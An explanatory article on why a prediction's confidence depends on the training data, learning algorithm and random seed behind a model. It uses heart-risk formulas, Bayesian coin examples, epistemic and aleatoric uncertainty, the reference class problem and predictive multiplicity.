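# Why a prediction's confidence depends on the model and training data behind it

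## What a confidence number is and what goes into it

In machine learning and statistics, a confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own prediction. For example, a weather model gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance, or an image classifier labels a photograph "cat" with 93% confidence. People use these numbers to decide whether to act on a prediction or check it first. The 93% comes from one particular trained model, although the usual phrasing ("93% sure that this is a cat") makes it sound like a fact about the photograph. A model with different training data or assumptions will usually assign a different number to the same photograph.

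US doctors estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years with one of two published formulas, the pooled cohort equations of 2013 or the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, applied both to the same 3,785 US adults. The average risk was 8.0% under the older equations and 4.3% under PREVENT. For people aged 70 to 75, it was 22.8% and 10.2%. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a clinicians' version of the new US cholesterol guideline, PREVENT's estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower for the same risk factors. So a patient with a risk of 8% under the older equations typically has a risk of 4% to 5% under PREVENT, and confidence in the prediction "no heart attack or stroke" rises from 92% to 95% or 96%.

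Which model best estimates a patient's risk depends on the population in which accuracy is measured. Guideline Central credits PREVENT with more accurate estimates, overall and in every demographic subgroup. But *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a large US cohort study, found that PREVENT underestimated the risk among people who took no statins, and that the older equations came closer. A doctor deciding whether to start a patient on statins arguably wants the risk without statins.

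The guideline's treatment thresholds changed along with the model. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton) gives the new cut-off for recommending cholesterol-lowering drugs as a ten-year risk of 5%, down from 7.5% under the older equations. A risk of 6% now leads to a recommendation to treat if it comes from PREVENT, but was too low for the corresponding recommendation under the older equations. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using the new equations with the old cut-off would have removed about 10.4 million adults from the group taking statins or advised to take them, and that the lower cut-off restored about 7.4 million of them.

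### Input, training set, algorithm, model

Some notation makes the dependence explicit. The input, $x$, is the case a prediction is about, such as a patient record, an image, or a question. The training set, $D$, is the set of examples a model learned from, usually pairs of an input and its known outcome. The learning algorithm, $A$, is the procedure that turns $D$ into a model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard setting, in which the algorithm searches a family of candidate models for one with low average error on $D$. Here, $A$ includes everything that guides the search: the model family, the measure of error, the settings, and the random seed, which is the number that fixes any random choices.

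Running $A$ on $D$ yields the trained model, a fixed predictor $f = A(D)$. Give it $x$ and it returns a probability for each possible outcome. If it predicts the outcome $\hat{y}$, the confidence is

$$c(x, D, A) = f(\hat{y} \mid x), \quad \text{where } f = A(D).$$

A confidence number depends on $D$ and $A$ as well as on the input $x$. Software usually shows it as if it were $c(x)$, because someone else fixed $D$ and $A$ before the user arrived. This shorthand is harmless until someone compares numbers across models, or retrains the model and expects the numbers to stay the same.

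The two heart formulas differ in both $D$ and $A$, because PREVENT draws on more recent patient groups, drops race, and adds kidney function and statin use. $x$ also changes a little, because the formulas use different fields of the patient's record. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) give a cleaner example in *Individual predictions matter*. They trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times on the same images with the same settings, changing only the seed, which controlled only the order in which the images went in. One radiograph's pneumonia score ranked at the 48th percentile of all scores in one run and at the 95th in another.

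### Three meanings of "confidence"

People use the word for at least three different quantities, and many arguments about whether a confidence is "right" mix them up.

A *raw output score* is a number the model computes on the way to its answer. It can be any real number, and a standard function called the sigmoid converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), a score of 3 becomes 95.26%. With language models, confidence is computed from the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) takes the probabilities of the tokens "0" and "1", rescales them to add up to one, and treats the result as the model's confidence. Rescaling makes the numbers mathematically valid probabilities, but whether events happen at those rates has to be tested.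 *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that they did not for the image and language networks it tested.

A *predictive probability*, written $p(y \mid x, D, A)$, is the probability of outcome $y$ for input $x$, given the training data $D$ and the modelling assumptions $A$. The outcome is something in the world, such as whether this patient will have a stroke. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the Bayesian version, which averages the predictions of all candidate models, weighting each model by how plausible it is given the training data.

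An *estimate that this model's prediction is right* is instead about the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) shows this in its prompts, which ask one language model for the chance that another, named model answers a given question correctly. The judging model sees only the question in one variant and also sees the answer in another.

A model's chance of being right can differ from an outcome's probability, even when the model estimates that probability correctly. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and two models both assign heads a probability of 0.7. One always predicts heads and is right 70% of the time. The other picks its answer at random, heads with probability 0.7, and is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the underlying distinction for language models, between estimating a distribution over outcomes and returning a single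 response.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that when a language model answers a yes-or-no question, its stated confidence refers to the label it chose. A "no" at 0.95 therefore means a 5% probability of "yes", and a "yes" at 0.55 means 55%. Ranking cases by stated confidence without first converting it to the probability of "yes" would put the "no" above the "yes".

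### Uncertainty, calibration and misspecification

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is what would remain about an outcome if one knew its true probabilities for the given features. For a coin known to be fair, all the uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50%, as for the coin, but a dictionary would remove the doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the features and models under consideration. A system that only reports the output of a single trained model leaves out the epistemic part. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) assign such a system an epistemic uncertainty of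 zero by construction, however little data it learned from.

A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Under the definition in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), if a calibrated model gives a label a probability of 0.8 in each of many cases, about 80% of those cases should carry the label. Calibration is a property of a model on a population of cases, not of a single prediction.

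*Misspecification* means that no model the learner can reach matches the process that produced the data. For example, a learner that fits only straight lines is misspecified if the relationship is curved. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a learner is misspecified, the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, converges under standard conditions on the closest model available. More data reduces the uncertainty about which line is best but doesn't remove the error that comes from fitting a line to a curve.

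### The next toss of a coin

Gruber and colleagues treat the coin toss as a prediction problem with no input features, where the only question is whether the next toss will be heads. Any change in the answer must therefore come from $D$ or $A$.

Call the coin's long-run frequency of heads $\theta$. The learner doesn't know $\theta$ and starts from a prior, a distribution over its possible values. Let the prior be uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Now two tosses come up heads. The probability of that result is $\theta^2$ for a coin with bias $\theta$, so the plausibility of each $\theta$ becomes proportional to $\theta^2$. Scaled to a total of one, the updated distribution (the posterior) is $3\theta^2$. The predictive probability of heads is the average of $\theta$ under it:

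$$p(\text{heads} \mid D, A) = \int_0^1 \theta \cdot 3\theta^2 \, d\theta = \frac{3}{4}.$$

The general rule uses the Beta family of distributions, of which the uniform prior is the member Beta(1,1). Starting from Beta($a$, $b$) and seeing $k$ heads in $N$ tosses gives the posterior Beta($a+k$, $b+N-k$), and the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+N}.$$

With the uniform prior, five heads in ten tosses give heads a probability of $6/12$, or 1/2. A Beta(10,10) prior describes someone who already leans towards a fair coin, about as strongly as a person who began with the uniform prior and then saw nine heads and nine tails. For that learner, two heads in two tosses give heads a probability of only $12/22$. Haußmann and colleagues use the milder Beta(2,2) prior in their coin example and compare it with a method that has no prior and reports the observed frequency $k/N$,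 which is 100% after two heads in two tosses.

| Learning algorithm | Tosses seen | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 2 heads in 2 | 3/4 |
| Uniform prior | 5 heads in 10 | 1/2 |
| Beta(2,2) prior | 2 heads in 2 | 4/6, about 0.67 |
| Beta(10,10) prior | 2 heads in 2 | 12/22, about 0.55 |
| Observed frequency | 2 heads in 2 | 1 |

All five rows give answers to the same question about the same coin, and none contains an arithmetic mistake. With enough tosses, these methods would converge on the coin's actual bias. In the simulation by Haußmann and colleagues, with a true bias of 0.35, the posterior still resembles the prior after one toss, and by 10,000 tosses the prior's influence has almost vanished. After two tosses, though, the choice of algorithm alone changes the answer by up to 45 percentage points.

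Equal probabilities can also mislead, because they can rest on different amounts of data. With the same uniform prior, the probability of heads is 1/2 before any tosses and $501/1002$, also 1/2, after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One more toss changes the first probability to 2/3 if the coin lands heads or 1/3 if it lands tails, but changes the second only to 0.5005 or 0.4995.

The two learners' posteriors differ in spread, which is lost in the averaging step. The standard deviation of $\theta$ is about 0.29 before any tosses and about 0.016 after 1,000. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is 1/4 in both cases. Haußmann and colleagues give a formula for splitting this variance. The epistemic part is the variance of $\theta$, which is a third of the total for the learner with no data and about a tenth of one percent for the learner with 1,000 tosses. Hüllermeier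 and Waegeman make the same point with a more extreme comparison, in which complete ignorance about a coin and complete certainty that it is fair both give heads a probability of 1/2.

The difference between having no data and having 1,000 tosses doesn't matter if the bet has to happen now, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this argument to defend a single probability. It does matter if the learner can wait. Suppose the bet pays one dollar at even odds, so that its expected value is zero for both learners, and each can see one more toss before betting. Betting on whichever side came up raises the expected gain to a third of a dollar for the learner with no data, but only to a tenth of a cent for the learner with 1,000 tosses.

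### Where variation in a trained model comes from

The coin calculation was exact and its assumptions were in plain view. A neural network's rarely are. Haußmann and colleagues separate four reasons why a trained model may differ from the true outcome probabilities in the place where people use it:

- finite data: another sample of the same size would have produced another model
- training randomness: the same data with another seed can end in another model
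- model assumptions: the family of candidates may not contain the truth, as with the straight lines
- change of domain: the cases the model meets in use may come from a different process than its training examples, as if someone had swapped the coin

Gruber and colleagues add the quality of the data, since measurement errors, missing values and wrong labels in $D$ also affect the model.

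## Why no confidence belongs to an input alone

The coin table leaves room for a reply. Perhaps the coin has one correct probability of heads, and the five rows are just better and worse guesses at it. On that view confidence is a property of the input after all, and models disagree only because some of them are wrong. The argument against this view goes as follows:

1. A probability for a single case is relative to some body of information and assumptions.
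2. Beyond the input itself, a model's information and assumptions come from its training set $D$ and learning algorithm $A$.
3. Two learners with different training sets can both reason correctly and give the same input $x$ different probabilities.
4. So no number attached to $x$ alone can be the confidence of both.

Step 4 is plain logic, because a function of $x$ returns only one number for each $x$. Most of the dispute is about step 1, particularly whether physical chances are an exception to it.

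### Which group does the patient belong to?

In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how probable it was that John Smith, an Englishman aged fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. The survival rate is much lower among people with tuberculosis than among Englishmen of fifty, and Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others. A frequency is always a frequency within some class, so nobody can give a probability for Smith without first choosing a class for him. Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

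Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but which statistics are reliable depends on how much data one has. An insurer with 200 records has to stop at a broader class than an insurer with two million, even though both follow his advice. A class narrowed to Smith alone has a survival rate of either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects every leading interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency, and that conditional probabilities are therefore the basic kind. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about Smith to condition on.

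Some machine learning methods literally choose a reference class. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort cases into groups, then reports how often each outcome occurred among the training examples in the group. A tree with different questions can put the same case in a different group. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across predictions made about many people at once. But these tools can't solve it for one individual, and the confidence in a single prediction is about one individual.

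An obvious response is to use everything one knows about the case. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this a rule, the requirement of total evidence. He held that a probability of this kind relates a hypothesis to a body of evidence, so "the probability of rain" is incomplete until someone adds "given these observations". The requirement specifies which evidence to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes this as the total relevant evidence available to a scientist, or to the scientific community, at the time.

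That identifies one body of evidence for each person at each moment, but not one that everyone shares. It also matters to anyone who uses a model. If a doctor knows about a chest pain that the patient's record leaves out, the doctor should not adopt the model's 95%, even if the model made the best possible use of the record.

### Mistaking a state of knowledge for a feature of the world

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought people in every field that uses probability make the same mistake about it. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he called it the mind projection fallacy and distinguished two forms. People may mistake something they imagined for a real property of nature. They may also mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, concluding that nothing settles what will happen because they can't tell what will happen.

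Jaynes supported this with a calculation about random counts, such as the clicks of a radiation detector. Suppose clicks arrive at an average rate of five per minute and, given this rate, the counts in different minutes are independent. The expected number for the first minute is five. If we then learn that the first two minutes produced 16 clicks in total, the expected number for the first minute becomes eight, half the total, and the rate of five no longer affects it. The clicks in the second minute can't have physically affected those in the first, so the probabilities had to change solely because the information did.

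In another of Jaynes's examples, the probability of at least eight successes in ten trials is 0.46. If only three of the first six trials succeed, eight successes are impossible and the probability is zero. Both probabilities are correct for the same ten trials, and they differ because the person giving the second has seen the first six results.

### How training supplies the information

A trained model makes a prediction from the input $x$ and what it learned in training. If the system first searches the web or a database, the results become part of $x$. Everything else comes from the training data $D$ and the training procedure $A$, because the model is $A(D)$.

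The assumptions in $A$ can change a prediction's confidence even when the data are identical. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that classifies points on a plane as positive or negative. It assumes that some rectangle contains all the positives and none of the negatives, and it keeps every rectangle that fits the training data. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, every remaining rectangle contains one new point and excludes another, so the learner is certain that the first is positive and the second is negative. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, then for each of these two points, some rectangles that fit the same training data contain it and others don't, so neither prediction is certain any more.

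A learner can't avoid this by assuming nothing, because unless it restricts the candidates, any answer about a new point would be consistent with the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this kind of restriction, known as an inductive bias, essential for learning from data.

### Two learners and one coin

Step 3 needs a definition of "reason correctly" that doesn't make the step trivially true. Suppose a mint produces coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ann and Ben both know this, so they rightly start from the uniform prior. Each privately tosses the same coin twice. Ann sees two heads and Ben sees two tails. By the rule for coins given earlier, Ann's probability that the next toss lands heads is $3/4$ and Ben's is $1/4$.

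Neither has made a mistake. Over many coins from this mint, the next toss lands heads three times in four when Ann has seen two heads, and one time in four when Ben has seen two tails. Both are perfectly calibrated and have used all their evidence. Yet for one coin in 15, one of them sees two heads and the other sees two tails, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by 50 percentage points.

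Someone who had watched all four tosses would give heads a probability of $1/2$. A fifth toss would change that to $4/7$ if it landed heads or $3/7$ if it landed tails. So $1/2$ is the right answer for a person with four tosses, not a real confidence that Ann's and Ben's answers approximate.

Ann and Ben have different evidence, so this example doesn't rely on the disputed philosophical claim that two people with the *same* evidence can reasonably disagree. Differences caused by random seeds are harder to defend, because the order in which a chest X-ray classifier receives its training images is not evidence about anyone's lungs. When Zech and colleagues' reruns gave one radiograph very different scores, at most one of those scores could have been the best use of the evidence. The score still depends on the run that produced it, but unlike Ann and Ben's disagreement, this dependence is a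 flaw in the training method.

### Radioactive decay

Radioactive decay is the hardest case for step 1. An atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has about a 5.5% chance of decaying within a year. Most physicists don't think this chance reflects anyone's ignorance. The atom would have the same chance if nobody had ever studied it. If the atom is the input, then the 5.5% probability seems to belong to the input alone.

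Jaynes rejected this interpretation of quantum theory, arguing that no experiment could show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one. That is a minority view, and experiments on Bell's inequalities have almost ruled out hidden causes that act only locally. But the argument about confidence doesn't depend on Jaynes's view, and it holds even if chances are real.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), accepted real chances and asked how they should guide belief. The answer was a rule called the Principal Principle. Let $C$ be a reasonable person's degrees of belief before any evidence, $A$ an outcome, and $E$ the evidence. Then

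$$C(A \mid \text{the chance of } A \text{ is } r, \text{ and } E) = r.$$

In words, someone who knows that the chance of heads is 50% should be 50% confident of heads. Other evidence makes no difference, even a record of 86 heads in the last 100 tosses, as long as the person remains certain of the chance. The rule needs one restriction, which is that $E$ must not contain direct news of the outcome. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads. Anyone who has looked into it should be nearly certain of heads, whatever the chance was. (Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, but the change makes no practical difference for coins and atoms.)

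The principle links belief to what a person thinks the chance is. Lewis works through a case in which someone gives a 27% probability to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Their confidence in heads should be the weighted average:

$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

The coin's actual chance enters this calculation only as one of the possibilities. Lewis warns against reading the principle as requiring your confidence to equal the actual chance. You would then have to be 50% confident about any fair coin, whether or not you thought it was fair, which Lewis calls absurd.

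So a chance can belong to a physical set-up while a model's estimate of it doesn't. Two laboratories that don't know tritium's decay rate might each watch 100 tritium atoms for a year. If each atom has a 5.5% chance of decaying in that time, one laboratory could easily see three decays and the other eight. With a uniform prior, their probabilities that the next atom will decay within a year would be $4/102$ and $9/102$, or about 3.9% and 8.8%. These confidences differ because the laboratories saw different data, even though the atom's chance of decaying is the same for both.

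The chance doesn't belong to $x$ either, if $x$ is what a model receives. Lewis notes that calling a coin fair is shorthand. Strictly, the chance belongs to the coin, the tosser, the air and the landing surface together. It also changes with time. In another of his examples, a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each turn has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, then rises to 78% by 11:45 after some good ones. A patient record or a photograph only partly describes such a set-up, so two patients with identical records can have different chances of a stroke.

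Much of what classifiers predict is already fixed when they predict it. On Lewis's account, there is now no chance that the past was different, so if a photograph shows a cat, the chance that it does is 100%. A classifier's 93% must therefore describe how well the available information settles the question, not the chance that the photograph shows a cat.

The objection is partly right. When everyone knows the chance of an outcome, their confidences should agree, whatever data they learned it from. Physicists who know tritium's half-life, for example, don't need to say whose measurements they used. Few machine learning systems know the chances this way, because they have to estimate them from the same data they use for everything else.

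### What counts as noise depends on the features

A more modest objection, which doesn't rely on physical chance, is that the confidence belonging to $x$ is $p(y \mid x)$, the proportion of cases with outcome $y$ among all cases with features $x$. Its definition involves no training set or learning algorithm, and a good learner will converge on it given enough data and a wide enough family of models.

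It is a sensible target, but any estimate of it still depends on the data used. The target itself depends on the population, as in Venn's example, and on which features someone chose to record, so the case alone doesn't determine it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that uncertainty also depends on the features available to the learner. In their example, two classes of points overlap when the learner has only one feature. Even a learner with the true probabilities could not tell the classes apart in the region of overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely and removes the aleatoric uncertainty.

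Adding features gives the model more to learn from the same data. With 1,000 patients and one yes-or-no feature, each group has about 500 patients if the feature splits them evenly. With ten such features, there are 1,024 possible combinations, or fewer than one patient per combination on average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that adding features generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty. In their view, the division between the two also depends on the possible outcomes and the population.

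Engineers reached a similar view by studying structural failures. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (or aleatoric) if the modeller doesn't. The label therefore depends on a judgement made within a model. For example, an engineer who treats the strength of a steel beam as random noise could instead reduce the uncertainty by measuring the beam.

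The subtitle of their paper is *Does it matter?*, and they answer yes partly because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events statistically dependent. For example, a learner with a uniform prior on the coin's bias and no data gives heads a probability of $1/2$ on each of the next two tosses. But it gives two heads a probability of $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, because a first head would be evidence that the coin favours heads. For a coin known to be fair, the probability of two heads is $1/4$. The confidence in each single toss is the same in both cases, but the learner with no data is more likely to be wrong about both tosses. Similarly, an engineer who is unsure about the quality of a batch of steel could be wrong about every beam from that batch at once.

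In earthquake forecasting, a US expert committee on seismic hazard asked analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate and to show users the epistemic part in full. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review published by National Academies Press, says that much if not most of the effort in such an analysis would go into handling uncertainty. It also recognises that how uncertainty is divided between the two kinds depends on the model used.

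### More data or different data

Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (June 2026), Young gave a small counterexample in which the source of the data matters as well as the amount.

An imaginary sealed box has two buttons, numbered 0 and 1, and a lamp that lights up red or green. Button 0 gives a random colour at every press. Button 1 always gives the same colour, which the factory chose by tossing a fair coin with result $J$. Every training example is a press of button 0, so in Young's notation all the training data lie at $X=0$. The task is to predict the colour button 1 will give, so the query is at $X=1$.

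The presses of button 0 carry no information about $J$. After ten of them, or ten million, the learner's probability of green at $X=1$ is still $1/2$. Young measures the remaining uncertainty with the standard formula, which splits the total into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Write $Y_\star$ for the colour in question:

$$\underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y_\star \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

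$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The epistemic term, called mutual information, is how much learning $J$ would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Here the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is epistemic. The aleatoric part is zero because anyone who knew $J$ would know the colour. Pressing button 1 once removes the uncertainty, but pressing button 0 doesn't reduce it, however many times it is pressed.

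Young also analyses a noisy version. If button 1 gives the factory's colour only 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and about 0.53 are epistemic. The table shows the epistemic part in both versions, averaged over what the learner might see.

| Training data | Epistemic uncertainty at $X=1$, no noise | Epistemic uncertainty at $X=1$, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
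| Ten million examples at $X=0$ | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| One example at $X=1$ | 0 | 0.21 bits |
| Ten examples at $X=1$ | 0 | less than 0.01 bits |

Young proves that this effect persists when the training data occasionally include $X=1$, and that it fades gradually as the overlap grows. If one training example in a million comes from $X=1$, then in the noisy version a learner with 780,000 examples still has at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty.

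Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how someone acquires data. The bit at $X=1$ is irreducible if they only collect more of the same data, but easily reducible if they press the other button. This gives three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

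A defender of the usual definition could say that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this abandons the stated definition, because it makes reducibility relative to a way of acquiring data. People also tend to use the narrower meaning in practice. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, and in the box example they would collect all of them from button 0.

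The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can change even when the prediction stays the same. In another of Young's examples, $J$ and $Y_\star$ are independent fair bits, and the learner has to predict $Y_\star$. Knowing $J$ wouldn't help, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric. Then a sensor reveals whether the two bits differ. The probability that $Y_\star$ is 1 is still $1/2$, but learning $J$ would now reveal $Y_\star$, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic.

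### Does averaging over all models remove the dependence?

If a confidence depends on the choice of model, it seems natural to average over every candidate. This is what the Bayesian method does. With $h$ for a candidate model, the formula is

$$p(y \mid x, D, A) = \int p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D)\, dh, \qquad p(h \mid D) \propto p(h)\, p(D \mid h).$$

The average no longer depends on any single $h$, but its weights $p(h \mid D)$ still depend on the training data and on the prior $p(h)$, which comes from $A$. Ann and Ben averaged over every possible coin and still disagreed. The average also covers only the candidates on the list, so it leaves out the chance that none of them is right.

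Choosing a neutral prior doesn't remove the dependence on $A$, because there are several ways to be neutral. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the chance of heads gives heads a probability of $1/2$ before any tosses. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the chance of getting two heads in a row gives a single head a probability of $2/3$. After two heads, their probabilities for another head are $3/4$ and $4/5$. Solomonoff induction, which averages over every computable hypothesis, has the same problem. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language.

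In special cases, part of the dependence disappears. In Jaynes's detector example, anyone who knows that there were 16 clicks in two minutes should expect eight in the first minute, whatever they believed about the rate beforehand. Jaynes proves that the result is the same whether the rate is known or unknown. The answer still depends on the 16 observed clicks and on the assumption that the rate stayed constant.

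### Can people still share their confidences?

If every confidence is conditional on a training set, an algorithm and a seed, it may seem impossible to communicate one to someone else. A patient, for example, can't do much with a probability if interpreting it requires 50 million training examples.

People don't need to exchange all of that every time, because they can often agree on it in advance. Two doctors who both use PREVENT have the same $D$ and $A$, so they can tell each other that a patient's risk is 6% without discussing the data behind the formula. They would misunderstand each other only if one of them used the older equations instead without saying so.

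When two people have seen different evidence, a short summary may be enough for one to use what the other knows. Suppose Ann tells Ben only that her probability of heads is $3/4$. Ben, who has seen two tails, can't tell how to use this, because Ann would give the same number after two heads in two tosses or after 749 heads in 998. In the first case Ben should move to $1/2$, and in the second to about 0.75. If Ann also says how many tosses she saw, Ben can work out how many were heads and add his own two tosses.

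Neural networks rarely allow such a compact summary, because no single count measures the evidence behind a prediction for a particular input. A user can still treat the output as evidence, and Carnap's requirement applies to the fact that this model gave 93% as it does to any other fact. How much that fact should change the user's belief depends on what the user already knows and how well the model has done on similar cases, so the user at least needs to know which model it was.

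## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same case

Good models often give the same case different confidences, so it matters which model produced the number. *Predictive multiplicity* is when several models are about equally accurate but give the same case different predictions.

In a made-up example, two models predict heart disease in 400 people, one using only smoking and the other using only blood pressure.

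| Group (100 people each) | Get heart disease | Smoking model | Blood pressure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers, normal blood pressure | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Non-smokers, high blood pressure | 15 | 10% | 40% |
| Smokers, normal blood pressure | 15 | 40% | 10% |
| Smokers, high blood pressure | 65 | 40% | 40% |

Of the 200 non-smokers, 20 get heart disease, which matches the smoking model's prediction of 10%. Its prediction of 40% for the 200 smokers also matches the observed rate, as do the other model's predictions when people are grouped by blood pressure. Both models are therefore calibrated. Both predict "no heart disease" for everyone and are right 75% of the time. Both also have a Brier score of 0.165, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1).

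One model gives a non-smoker with high blood pressure a 10% risk of heart disease, and the other gives a 40% risk. The first therefore predicts "no heart disease" with 90% confidence and the second with 60%, and none of these performance measures gives a reason to prefer either number.

### Measuring the disagreement

The usual measures compare a baseline model with every competitor whose accuracy is within some tolerance of it. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) defined two of them in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, they found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% at a 1% accuracy tolerance.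 Ambiguity is higher because different competitors change the predictions for different people. In a version of the data about violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

These figures count changes in a yes-or-no prediction, so a change from 49% to 51% counts as much as one from 10% to 90%. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, found that 100 sampled models with similar error gave conflicting predictions for 38% of COMPAS cases. The rate was 50% in a dataset of US high school students. They attribute such high rates to models that give the possible classes similar scores in most cases. Many of the conflicting predictions may therefore come from probabilities that are close together.

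*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) avoids this problem by counting a case only if its estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. If that amount is 20 percentage points, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 50% in the heart disease example. For a single person, the most informative measure is probably the range of probabilities across the competing models, such as 10% to 40%.

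### Patients' risks under different models

English family doctors use a formula called QRISK to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) used the records of about 3.9 million patients to test how much a patient's estimated risk depends on how the formula is built. The threshold for statins at the time was a 10% risk. Model A had the same risk factors as QRISK2, the version then in use. Models B and C added further medical factors, D added the calendar year, and E added the region of England. Model F used E's formula but filled in missing measurements from the rest of the patient's record, while the other models used an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

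They then compared the models on 200,000 women and 200,000 men whose records they had set aside. For women with a risk of 9% to 10% under model A, the middle 95% of risks under model F ran from 4.4% to 16.3%. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Model A's own 95% confidence interval for these women averaged 9.1% to 9.9%. That interval is calculated as if model A's form were correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which model to use.

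The models scored almost the same on the usual performance measure, Harrell's C, which is the chance that the patient with the higher predicted risk in a random pair has a heart attack or stroke sooner. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.87 for women and from 0.84 to 0.85 for men.

Calendar year had the largest effect, because the rate of cardiovascular disease was falling by about 4% a year. Pate and colleagues estimated that switching from model A to model F would move 3.8 million of the 6.7 million people in England with a risk above 10% to below it. Model A therefore seems outdated rather than as good as model F. Harrell's C can't detect this because it depends only on how patients rank, but a calibration check on recent patients could. Calendar year doesn't explain all the disagreement, though. Model B, which mainly adds conditions such as migraine and severe mental illness, already gave the same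 group of women risks from 8.0% to 13.5%.

Pate and colleagues varied the modelling choices while keeping the patients the same. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, instead varied the training patients, using a method called the bootstrap. From a training set of $N$ patients, they draw $N$ at random with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all. They repeat every step of the model-building on this sample and use the resulting model to predict the risks of the original patients. After at least 200 repetitions, the spread of a patient's predictions indicates how much that patient's predicted risk would vary between training sets of that size.

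*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) used data on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The table shows how the predictions for a patient varied when the researchers built models from all the patients or from random subsets.

| Patients in training set | Original predicted risk of death | Approximate range across refitted models | Source |
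|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 10% to 80% | Riley and Collins |
| 500 | 20% | 0% to 80% | Riley and colleagues |
| 752 | 40% | 20% to 60% | Riley and Collins |
| 40,830 | 20% | 15% to 25% | Riley and colleagues |

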